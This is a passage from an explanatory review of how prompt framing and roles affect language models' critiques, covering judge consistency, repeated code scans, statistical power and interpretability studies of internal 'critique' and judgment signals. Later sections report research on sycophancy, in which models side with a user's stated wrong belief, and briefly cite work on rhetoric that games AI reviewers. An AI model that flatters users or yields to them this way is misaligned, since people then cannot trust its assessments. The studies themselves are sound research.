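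There is also little evidence that creative roles add ability. The prompt about different fields matched the creative role's average without assigning any identity, so the role was not necessary. In Moon and colleagues' tests, an expert prompt designed for the alternative uses task scored lower for originality than the plain request (2.28 compared with 2.63).

In another of their tests, Gemma had to name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. An instruction to answer creatively lowered its score from 89.1 to 86.1. This was a task instruction, not a role, but it suggests that a general call for creativity can hurt performance when the request already specifies what to do.

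The best explanation is that a creative role mainly directs a model away from its most common answers. How well this works varies by model, with a large gain in Grok and a small one in Llama. A role could also help a model find better ideas, but none of these studies tested that directly. To test this, researchers would need to collect the same number of ideas with and without the role, then have people rate the best ones for originality and usefulness without knowing which prompt produced them.

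Evidence suggests that using a different persona in each new chat produces more varied ideas than repeating one creative role. Deng and colleagues suggest choosing personas whose needs differ in ways that matter for the product. A fitness company might use a mother returning to exercise after childbirth, a physical therapist, a competitive powerlifter and someone in the countryside with no gym nearby. Their experiment used randomly chosen personas, though, so it didn't test whether carefully chosen ones work better.

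## How much does a model's critique change from one run to the next?

Variation between runs helps when someone wants many different ideas, but it makes critiques harder to compare. If a user asks for one review with a neutral prompt and another with a harsh one, the two will differ, but two runs of the neutral prompt might have differed just as much.

A model's score and the faults it lists can vary independently between runs. For example, it may give a paper 6 out of 10 in both runs but criticize the statistics in one and the missing literature in the other. It may also list the same three faults in both runs but score the paper 5 in the first and 7 in the second.

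### Measuring agreement between repeated scores

The simplest measure is the share of texts that get the same score in every run, but this share can be high by chance. If a model labels 95% of texts as sound and 5% as flawed in each of two runs, the runs would agree on 90.5% of the texts even if it assigned the labels at random.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

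D_o is the actual disagreement between runs, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce, given how often the model uses each score. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. If the two runs in the example agreed on 90% of the texts, alpha would be 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. If the model had labeled half the texts as flawed, the same 90% agreement would give 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80, which many researchers accept as good agreement. For scores on a scale, alpha can also give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 2 and 3.

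The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts instead of chance differences between runs. If each score is the average of k runs, then

ICC = V_texts / (V_texts + V_runs / k)

where V_texts is the variance between texts and V_runs is the variance between runs on the same text.

Both statistics depend on how much the texts differ. Suppose a model's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. If the papers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, the ICC for a single run is 0.80. If the papers are closer in quality and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the ICC falls to 0.50, although the model is just as consistent.

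Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A reliability statistic for this judge ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the texts varied in quality.

### Why two studies of scores disagree

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open models three times on the same material. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table shows alpha for each.

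| Model | Checking a summary | Comparing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the models reached 0.8. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent about coherence, but all three models were inconsistent about fluency.

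A later study, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found much higher consistency. It had 12 models score 977 Brazilian students' practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. A version of the ICC reached 0.80 with a single run for nine of the models and with two runs for the other three. The variance between runs, averaged over the models, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points.

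Temperature doesn't explain the gap between the studies, because it was 0.6 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The choice of model explains some of it, since Llama 3.1 was much less consistent than Qwen on the same tasks. But both studies tested Qwen3-32B, and in the second it reached 0.80 with only one run.

The task and the scale are more likely explanations. When two conversations are about equally good, a small change in a model's reasoning can reverse the verdict. In the essay study, the models scored five skills in steps of 40 points and the scores were added together, so a change of one step on one skill moved the total by only 4% of the scale. The essays also differed a lot in quality, with a standard deviation of about 117 points, which raises the ICC. If nearly all the summaries in the earlier study were fluent, the lack of variety could partly explain the low agreement about fluency.

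Reply length may matter too. Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens, so the models had little room to reason before scoring. The prompt for comparing conversations asked for an explanation before the verdict, which gives random differences more text in which to build up.

Within a single study, temperature has a clear effect. Sunkavalli attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between runs to random sampling, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the cheaper models had a single-run ICC of 0.90 to 1.00. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off sampling makes verdicts less accurate, but the losses in their experiment were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

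Scores for research papers also vary. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their six models review ten papers ten times. On a 1 to 10 scale, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, 0.85 for GLM 4.7, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Human reviewing is not very consistent either. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers, reports that two runs of the same model agreed more closely than human committees did. Different models agreed less with each other, and some pairs did worse than a random baseline.

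### A consistent score can still be wrong

The essay study mainly shows that running a biased judge repeatedly makes its score more precise but doesn't correct the bias. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, yet it needed only one run to reach 0.80.

Sonnet's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 243 points when Sunkavalli averaged three runs. If its run-to-run variance was typical of the 12 models, the error would have been about 246 points with one run and 242 with unlimited runs. Nearly all the error came from Sonnet's severity and its consistent disagreements with the human scores.

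The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they also contain errors. A second set of essays, in English, had scores from two trained raters. On three of its four essay tasks, even the best model's error was larger than the typical gap between the two raters' scores.

Comparing some of a model's scores with human ones reduces error more than extra runs do. Using ten human-scored essays to estimate and subtract each model's severity reduced the average error across the models from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot correct.

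Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even sharper contrast between consistency and accuracy in two small models. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of 300 answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The models' scores correlated with the average score from nine people at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, although the people agreed closely with one another. Llama was more consistent but less accurate, scoring answers an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

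A model's critique can change more between versions than between runs. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, about three times the average standard deviation between runs. An experimenter comparing two framings should therefore test both on the same version, preferably in alternating runs.

### Which faults appear every time?

Security researchers have some of the best data on repeated fault-finding, because they can match each reported fault to a place in the code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript projects, running each of five combinations of model and effort setting five times per project. The authors work for Snyk, which sells the code-scanning tool that supplied the reference list of vulnerabilities.

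Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 findings that were not on the list, of which only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in just one.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A report matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it pointed to the wrong line. Two extra findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all matched, so if a model repeated a finding but pointed to a different line in each run, it would be counted as several one-off findings.

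Repetition doesn't show whether an extra finding is real. In one project, all 25 runs reported a flaw that would let an attacker alter a database command. The report was wrong because the code printed the command without running it. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, but it was probably a real one that Snyk's tool had missed.

A model can also miss the same flaws consistently. On the largest project, Opus 4.6 at its high setting found similar faults in each run, but it missed every reference flaw that let users reach files outside the intended folder.

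Results varied widely by model and setting. At medium effort, Opus 4.6 reported five extra findings, three of which appeared in every run. Sonnet 4.6 reported 60, of which 37 appeared once.

### Stable totals, different faults

The pattern is clearer over more runs. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research (*The History Is the Detector*, 2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. In each scan, ordinary software first selected the same 8,115 suspicious pieces of code, and gpt-5-mini then judged whether each one contained a vulnerability.

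Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 locations, so the totals were fairly stable. Together, the scans reported 243 distinct locations. Only 56 of these appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. A typical scan included 55% of the combined list.

The same experiment seems far more consistent if we count every verdict, because 93.1% of the candidates got the same verdict in all ten scans. Most of those verdicts were that the code was fine. Even ten scans that each flagged a random 3% of the candidates would agree on about three-quarters of them.

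The model judged candidates in small batches, and when its verdict on one candidate changed between scans, its verdicts on others in the batch often changed too. Several objections in one reply may therefore depend on a single judgment, so an experimenter should not treat them as independent evidence.

Wu and colleagues also ran stronger models once on the same candidates. A single gpt-5-mini scan included 78% of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the overlap between two gpt-5-mini scans (79%). The difference between the two models' reports could therefore be run-to-run variation.

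A study of framing could use the same comparison, measuring how much the faults overlap between two neutral reviews, between two harsh ones, and between a neutral review and a harsh one. If all three overlaps are similar, there is little evidence that the harsh role changed which faults the model finds.

### Combining several reviews

If each run finds different faults, several runs together should find more than one. On average, three of Wu and colleagues' scans covered 76% of the combined list and five covered 86%. A second scan added 32 locations and a third added 18. Unlimited scans would find about 302 locations, according to a statistical estimate.

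Repeated scans can lengthen the list of findings and still miss most of the known vulnerabilities. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed. The scanning software passed only five of them to the model, which found four across the ten scans and usually one in a single scan. More scans turned up more of those five but could not find the other 16, because the model never received them.

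In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that five runs of one model reviewing code had only 27 correct findings in common. They then had a model read several reviews of the same code change, remove suggestions that seemed wrong and write a single combined review. They tested this method on 1,000 proposed changes from open-source projects.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, merging ten reviews raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4%. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 15.3% to 21.9%. Precision therefore stayed at about 17%, and merging roughly doubled the number of both correct and incorrect findings. Most of the gain came from the first five reviews. Merging five Flash reviews gave a slightly higher F1 than one review from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less.

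The result depends on the rule for merging runs. Suppose the neutrally prompted model from the earlier example, which flags 50% of flawed texts and 10% of sound ones, runs three times independently.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Flagged in any of three runs | 88% | 27% | 1.76 |
| Flagged in at least two of three runs | 50% | 3% | 1.91 |

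Accepting a flag from any run catches more flaws, while requiring flags from two runs removes most of the false alarms. Both rules improve d', a measure of how well flawed texts are told apart from sound ones, because independent mistakes partly cancel out.

Real runs are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller. Using different models doesn't fully solve this. In a study cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a panel of nine model judges shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes.

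Reviews submitted to conferences show a similar limit. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. A third review of a paper added 5.46 new problems on average in 2027, down from 6.12 the year before. The detector can make mistakes, but the result suggests that an extra model-written review adds less than an extra human one.

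### How many runs does a comparison need?

Comparing framings with a single run of each can easily give the wrong answer. In Song's experiment, two runs of the same self-review had F1 scores of 25.7% and 28.6%. That 2.9-point gap is larger than the 1.5-point gap between the average self-review and a review in a fresh session.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a harsh role lowers a model's score for one essay. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 between identical runs, which is within the range that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured. The role really does lower the average score by 0.5 points. With n runs of each framing, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

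SE = √(2 × 0.8² / n)

At the 5% level, the difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would make the measured one too small about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.5 equal to 2.80 × SE gives

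n = 2 × 0.8² × 2.80² / 0.5² ≈ 40

The researcher therefore needs about 40 runs with each framing, or 80 reviews of one essay. If the standard deviation were 0.5, about 16 runs per framing would be enough, but if it were 1.24, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the researcher would need about 97. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.25 points, would take four times as many runs.

Those runs would show the effect only on that essay. The role might lower the score of a weak essay by a full point and leave a strong one unchanged. Suppose the researcher tests m texts, with n runs of each framing on every text. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between texts, then

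Variance of the mean difference = τ² / m + 2σ² / (mn)

Adding texts reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the part that comes from run-to-run variation. In the next table, the total stays at 40 reviews per framing, with σ at 0.8 and τ at 0.5.

| Texts | Runs per framing on each text | Standard error of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.24 |
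| 20 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.20 |

An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 requires a standard error of about 0.18. A researcher could achieve this with about 48 texts and one run of each framing per text. With ten texts, the researcher would need 19 runs of each framing per text, or 190 reviews per framing. With fewer than eight texts, no number of runs would be enough.

One run per framing still allows a valid test when there are many texts, because the spread of the differences between texts already includes the run-to-run variation. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) offers some support for this. It estimated how six changes in writing style affected GPT-5 mini's review scores, using either one review per paper or the average of three, and the estimates differed by at most 0.044 points. Repeated runs are more useful when there are few texts, when the interest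 is in one particular text, or when the run-to-run variation is itself the question.

Repeating one prompt also can't show whether another wording would give a different result. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms at temperature 0. When the instructions were reworded in Sunkavalli's study, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed largely the same for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more for the English ones (0.56). Some of the runs should therefore use other wordings of the same framing.

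### Does a role make a model more or less consistent?

No published study seems to have tested whether giving a reviewer a role changes how consistent its critiques are from run to run. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In Haase and colleagues' experiment with plastic bottles, originality varied more between runs with the creative role, though this may be because its lists of ideas were shorter.

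*Stable Personas* (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about symptoms of ADHD 50 times in each of several roles. The researchers saw signs that answers were less stable without a role. But for Claude, the standard deviation was 0.88 without a role and between 0.80 and 1.21 with one. The roles described how strong the symptoms were, so they partly specified the answers. A role such as "skeptical reviewer" specifies much less about what a particular review should contain.

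A direct test would take more runs than most studies of critique have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the standard deviation of scores from 0.8 to 1.2, researchers would need about 50 runs with the role and 50 without it. They could spread these runs across several texts, as long as they ran each framing more than once on every text.

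## Do roles and tasks change a model's internal processing?

The evidence so far comes from what models write. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), researchers can also record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token while processing a prompt. They can then test a popular explanation of framing effects, that a request for criticism switches a model into a "critique mode" and a request for a story switches it into a "creative mode".

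### What would count as a critique mode?

Any change to a prompt changes the activations. If one prompt contains "list the errors" and another "write a story", a simple classifier could tell them apart from the activations, but this would show only that the model had processed different words. A distinct critique mode would have to meet four conditions:

- The same internal state appears with many different texts, such as an essay, a proof and a computer program.
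- The state doesn't depend on particular words or on tone. It appears with both "find the flaws" and "what would a referee object to?", and in both warm and harsh replies.
- It is stronger when the user asks for criticism than when the user asks for a summary or a continuation of the same text.
- Adding or removing it changes how well the model finds real flaws, and not just how many objections it makes or how stern they sound.

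If a model checked for errors to the same extent whatever the user asked, that would be an ability, not a mode.

### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. The layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its state. A state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two states as a direction in that space.

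Probing tests whether a model's internal state contains particular information. To look for a judgment about flaws, a researcher would run the model on many flawed and sound texts and record its state at one layer, at the last token of each prompt. They would then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the recorded states which texts are flawed, and test it on new texts. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random flawed text above a random sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

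A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and it may not even show that the model has inferred anything from the text. When Laubrock trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German chat messages, their median d' was 1.35, but a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 1.73.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The researcher averages the states from two groups of runs, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the state in a new run:

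v = average state in group A − average state in group B

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the state in the opposite direction. Pushing a state far enough in any direction will change the output, so researchers should also test random directions of the same length.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal state with one from another run. Suppose a prompt lists "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron" and asks for the value of "fruit". A second prompt is identical except that it asks for "metal". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the first. At a chosen layer, they replace the state at the word "fruit" in the question with the state at "metal" from the second prompt. If the answer changes from "mango" to "iron", the state at that word still controls the answer at that layer. If it doesn't change, the model has probably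 already passed the instruction on to other tokens.

### Where instructions and roles take effect

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used this kind of patching on three small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the state at the instruction's key word usually changed the answer when done in the early layers, but almost never did after a certain layer, which depended on the model and the task. Swapping the state at the prompt's last token had a weaker effect, and only after that layer.

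These models therefore seem to process a simple instruction at a fairly specific depth and then carry the result forward. This is far from a mode, because the instructions only told the models which of two one-word answers to give.

A model can also represent the purpose of a sentence separately from its words. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) presented the same sentence as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction. A probe could distinguish these uses across different prompt wordings, which resembles the second condition for a mode. However, the models often represented a passage's purpose without acting on it. For example, they might make claims that the evidence in the prompt did not support. The study did not test criticism as a purpose.

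Information about roles passes through the layers in a similar way. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in the system prompt of Llama 3.2 1B, describing the model as, for example, a "good student" or a "dumb student". On 14,024 multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the correct answer was only about 0.3 percentage points lower with negative descriptions than with positive ones.

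The two researchers then picked questions that the model got right in one role and wrong in another, and patched activations from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. The largest effects came from the MLP steps in layers 1 to 3 and the attention steps in layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP step, patching only the word that named the role worked nearly as well as patching every token. Apparently, early layers process the meaning of the role word, and attention in the middle layers moves that information to the place where the answer forms. The patching shows how the role affects the answer, but it can't show how large the effect usually is because it used only questions where the role mattered.

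### Do the effects of a role and a task add up?

If a skeptical reviewer who is asked to list errors enters a special state, the combination should do something that neither the role nor the task does alone. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested for such combined effects in Gemma-2-2B and two small Qwen models. For each pair, Xu compared four prompts, with a neutral role and task, the role only, the task only, or both. If h is the state at one layer and token, then

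Role effect = h(role only) − h(neutral)

Task effect = h(task only) − h(neutral)

Combined effect = h(both) − h(neutral)

Interaction = combined effect − role effect − task effect

The larger test paired eight roles, such as an engineer and a doctor, with six tasks, including three plan reviews and a haiku. At layer 14 of Gemma, the sum of the separate role and task effects pointed in roughly the same direction as the effect of using both together. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.82 at the last token of the prompt and 0.88 at the first token of the reply. The role and task effects were nearly unrelated to each other at the last token of the prompt (0.17).

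The interaction was not small, but it seemed to matter little in the early and middle layers. When Xu replaced the real state in those layers with the one predicted by simple addition, the probabilities of the next ten tokens changed very little. Replacing it in later layers changed them more.

Xu then checked whether replies contained terms typical of the role, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer. Each condition covered 24 combinations of role and review task.

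| Prompt and change at the last token | Replies with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Role included, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Role included, state replaced by the predicted sum | 14 of 24 |
| Role included, role effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| Role description deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the role effect at one point did almost nothing, because attention could still bring in the role description as the model wrote. In the reverse test, Xu deleted the role from the prompt and inserted the state from a run that had included it. This reduced the gap between the two runs' output probabilities only from 3.05 to 2.64, where 0 means identical. The role description therefore influences these models throughout the reply, not only at the start.

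However, the table is weak evidence for addition, because if removing the role effect at that token barely matters, a mistake in the predicted sum would barely matter either. The cosine similarities are better evidence. Xu's tasks included criticism and creative writing, but the study did not compare the states these two kinds of task produced.

### The critique vector

The published result closest to a critique mode comes from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake at the start of that reasoning and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models based on DeepSeek-R1 but smaller than it, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

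In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted reasoning gave 3 + 4 as 6. The largest model, R1-32B, continued from this error and concluded that she earns $20. It then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

The three R1 models corrected themselves in this way on 55% to 77% of a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen did so on only 20%, partly because it more often corrected the mistake openly in its reasoning. Phan and colleagues attribute the unspoken corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors.

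A simpler explanation is that the model ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. To test this, the team hid the original question, and R1-32B still recovered in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when the question was visible. But in the published example, the faulty reasoning still contained the numbers 3 and 4, and the final answer includes "3+4=7". A model that redid each sum while writing its final answer would recover just as well without detecting any error.

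The models rarely recovered from their own faulty reasoning. The published percentages imply that on the same kind of problem, without an inserted mistake, R1-32B gave the right final answer in about 9% of the cases where its reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion, and R1-8B did so in about 11%. A model's own mistakes probably come from something it finds harder than simple addition, where an inserted error is easy to correct.

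To find the critique vector, the team used 1,000 problems that the model answered correctly both when its reasoning was sound and when a mistake had been inserted into it. They averaged the model's internal states over each final answer, then subtracted the average for the sound runs from that for the runs with mistakes. The words this vector makes more likely include "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen and "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B.

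Adding the vector raised the share of errors the models located in a set of worked mathematics solutions by about five percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that share. Qwen's accuracy on inserted mistakes rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted.

Some of this may be a greater readiness to object, since steering also made Qwen reject more of the sound solutions. A combined score for flawed and sound solutions still improved, but a model that starts out too reluctant to object can raise such a score just by objecting more often. The team did not report d', which would help separate a better ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones from a greater readiness to object.

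The vector may also work partly through the word "Wait". In the same study, adding that word whenever the model was about to stop reasoning improved accuracy even without steering. Steering still helped after the team had added "Wait" several times, so the word can't explain the whole effect. The main experiments compared the vector with its reverse but not with random directions.

The benefits on ordinary problems are less clear. Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on school problems without inserted mistakes from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same model solved 96% of such problems in another part of the study. On a harder competition with 30 problems, R1-32B solved one more with steering.

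The vector meets some of the conditions for a mode. It came from school arithmetic but also affected performance on olympiad mathematics and logic problems, so it seems to apply to different texts. Steering also shows that it has a causal effect. However, the prompts that produced it asked the model to solve problems, not to criticize anything, so it is better evidence of an error-checking ability that operates without a request for criticism. Researchers could test whether a request strengthens this ability by comparing how far a model's states move along the vector when the user asks it to check a solution and when the user asks it to summarize the same solution.

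### A judgment can survive a change in wording

If a new prompt changes a model's verdict, the model may have judged the text differently, or it may have expressed the same judgment differently. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities. The main tests gave each of four open models a question, its own earlier answer and then a request such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No."

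The team trained probes to predict whether the answer was actually correct. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and question set, the probes' AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the answer, before the model received the request for a judgment. It rose to 0.812 after the request and 0.818 just before the verdict. Much of the information was therefore present before the request, but the request added to it.

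The earlier probe did slightly worse on the later states than it had before the request (0.703 after the request), so the request did not simply strengthen an existing signal. The model may have computed something new or stored the same information in a different form. Steering along the final probe's direction pushed the verdict toward "correct" in all 14 combinations, while random directions had essentially no effect.

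The team then changed how the model had to express its judgment. In one version, "No" meant that the answer was correct, and in another, the question was whether the answer was incorrect. They recorded the model's states for the same answer under pairs of differently phrased requests and subtracted one from the other. Since the answer hadn't changed, the differences reflected the phrasing. Most of these differences lay along a few directions, typically eight, which the team removed from the probe. The table shows AUROC for the model's verdict, the original probe and the adjusted probe on phrasings that weren't used to find these directions.

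| Phrasing | Verdict | Original probe | Adjusted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The original probe reached 0.815 with the ordinary yes-or-no question, so the adjusted probe recovered most of the loss. Halfway through the layers, even the original probe scored about the same (0.78 to 0.79) with the ordinary question, the negative question and the reversed meaning of "No". The differences appeared in the later layers. In these models, awkward phrasing mostly interfered with turning a judgment into a reply, and less with the judgment itself.

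A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgment changed. But Jang and colleagues varied only how the model had to answer a yes-or-no question. A harsh role or a claim of authorship gives the model new information, which could change its judgment as well as how it expresses that judgment.

Laubrock's study shows that a model can also contain useful information without forming a general judgment from it. Probes separated human-written from AI-written newspaper passages well, with a median d' of 2.66. But when the models were asked directly, they often performed at chance or worse. Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01, meaning that it tended to rate the human passages as more AI-like.

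When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper passages to chat messages, the probes tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages (d' near −0.5). Features associated with AI writing in the newspaper passages were associated with human writing in the chats. The models represented these features, but no single "written by AI" direction worked for both kinds of text. A probe for flawed writing would need the same test on an unfamiliar kind of text before anyone could say it detects a general judgment.

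Across six model families, the versions trained further to be assistants judged authorship worse than the original versions, by 0.34 in d' on average. In the two families where Laubrock patched states from one version into the other, the change came from the tokens after the text, from the middle layers onward, not from the text itself. Those tokens included the question, so the training had mainly changed how the models used the text to answer. Further training made several models much better at another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

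### What "I believe" changes

Models agree with a wrong answer more often when the user claims to believe it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal cause in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using multiple-choice questions and a method called the logit lens. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the states at earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would favor if it stopped there.

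Without an opinion in the prompt, Llama began to favor the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. When the user had stated a wrong belief, the answer matching that belief took the lead at around layer 19. Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. But they also report that Llama never strongly preferred the correct answer when the opinion was in the prompt, so the opinion may have prevented that preference from forming rather than reversed it.

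The team also patched states between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, inserting the state from the run without an opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the opposite swap raised agreement to 47%. They patched layer 32, the last layer, where the answer is nearly finished, so the result confirms that the two states lead to different answers but doesn't show where the difference began.

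Across seven models, agreement with a stated opinion was 13.6% higher on average with "I believe" than with "They believe". Inside Llama, the two versions looked similar until about layer 24, after which "I believe" moved the output probabilities further than "They believe" did from those the model gave when no opinion was stated. At the last layer, the model's internal states for a first-person and a third-person expert were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04.

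The third-person prompts attributed the belief to someone else, such as a professor of computer science, so the experiment varied who held the belief as well as the grammatical person. When Dubois and colleagues changed "I believe" to "the user believes", which kept the same believer, the effect was small.

Claimed expertise had little effect on agreement in Wang and colleagues' tests. At the last layer of Llama, the internal states for beginners, intermediate users and experts were very similar (0.90 to 0.997). States this similar can still contain a difference that a probe could detect, so the result doesn't justify the team's conclusion that the models don't represent expertise at all. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) gives some support to the weaker claim that expertise matters less than the opinion. In four of five models, replies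 that deferred to an authority depended more on the words asserting the answer, and less on the description of the expert, than replies that didn't.

Different kinds of sycophancy seem to share one internal state in some models but not in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes trained to detect sycophancy about facts or about opinions also detected the other kind in Gemma-3-12B, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were about 0.61 and 0.70.

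A probe may also detect only what the model has already written. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activations during reasoning predicted how strongly a model leaned toward the user's wrong answer. But for one model, Falcon-H1R, classifiers that used only the written reasoning did better than probes.

These studies used factual questions and stated opinions. None of them recorded what happens inside a model when a user says "I wrote this" and asks for criticism.

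### Does a model have an assessment before someone asks for it?

In an experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong, Corbinuw, a machinist, asked Grok, ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate a person from a conversation transcript, using ten differently framed questions, each in a new session. Corbinuw suggests that a model has no stable assessment of what it reads, or at least none it can reliably use, and instead builds a new one to suit each request.

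Grok gave one conversation 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it as a teacher would, and called it one of the strongest student dialogues it had seen. It gave the same conversation 4 when told to be as critical as possible, and wrote that the person had no real interest in technical details, although the conversation included a technical discussion of cosmology. Across two conversations, the framing of the question accounted for 71% to 95% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 33% and 56% for two people who took the same test.

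The comparison with people is weak because people could remember their earlier scores and try to be consistent, while each model started afresh. The share of variation is also unreliable with only ten scores. If ten scores fall into four groups, for example, the groups would account for 33% of the variation on average by chance alone. Asking a model to be as critical as possible is also asking for a different kind of evaluation, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked a stable view.

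Corbinuw also had each model write down its conclusions about the person, then asked the ten questions again with only that summary in the prompt. If the scores swung because the models had no settled assessment, writing one down should have reduced the swings. With the summary, framing accounted for less of the variation in Claude's scores (63%, down from 95%) and Grok's (80%, down from 92%), but more in ChatGPT's (85%, up from 71%).

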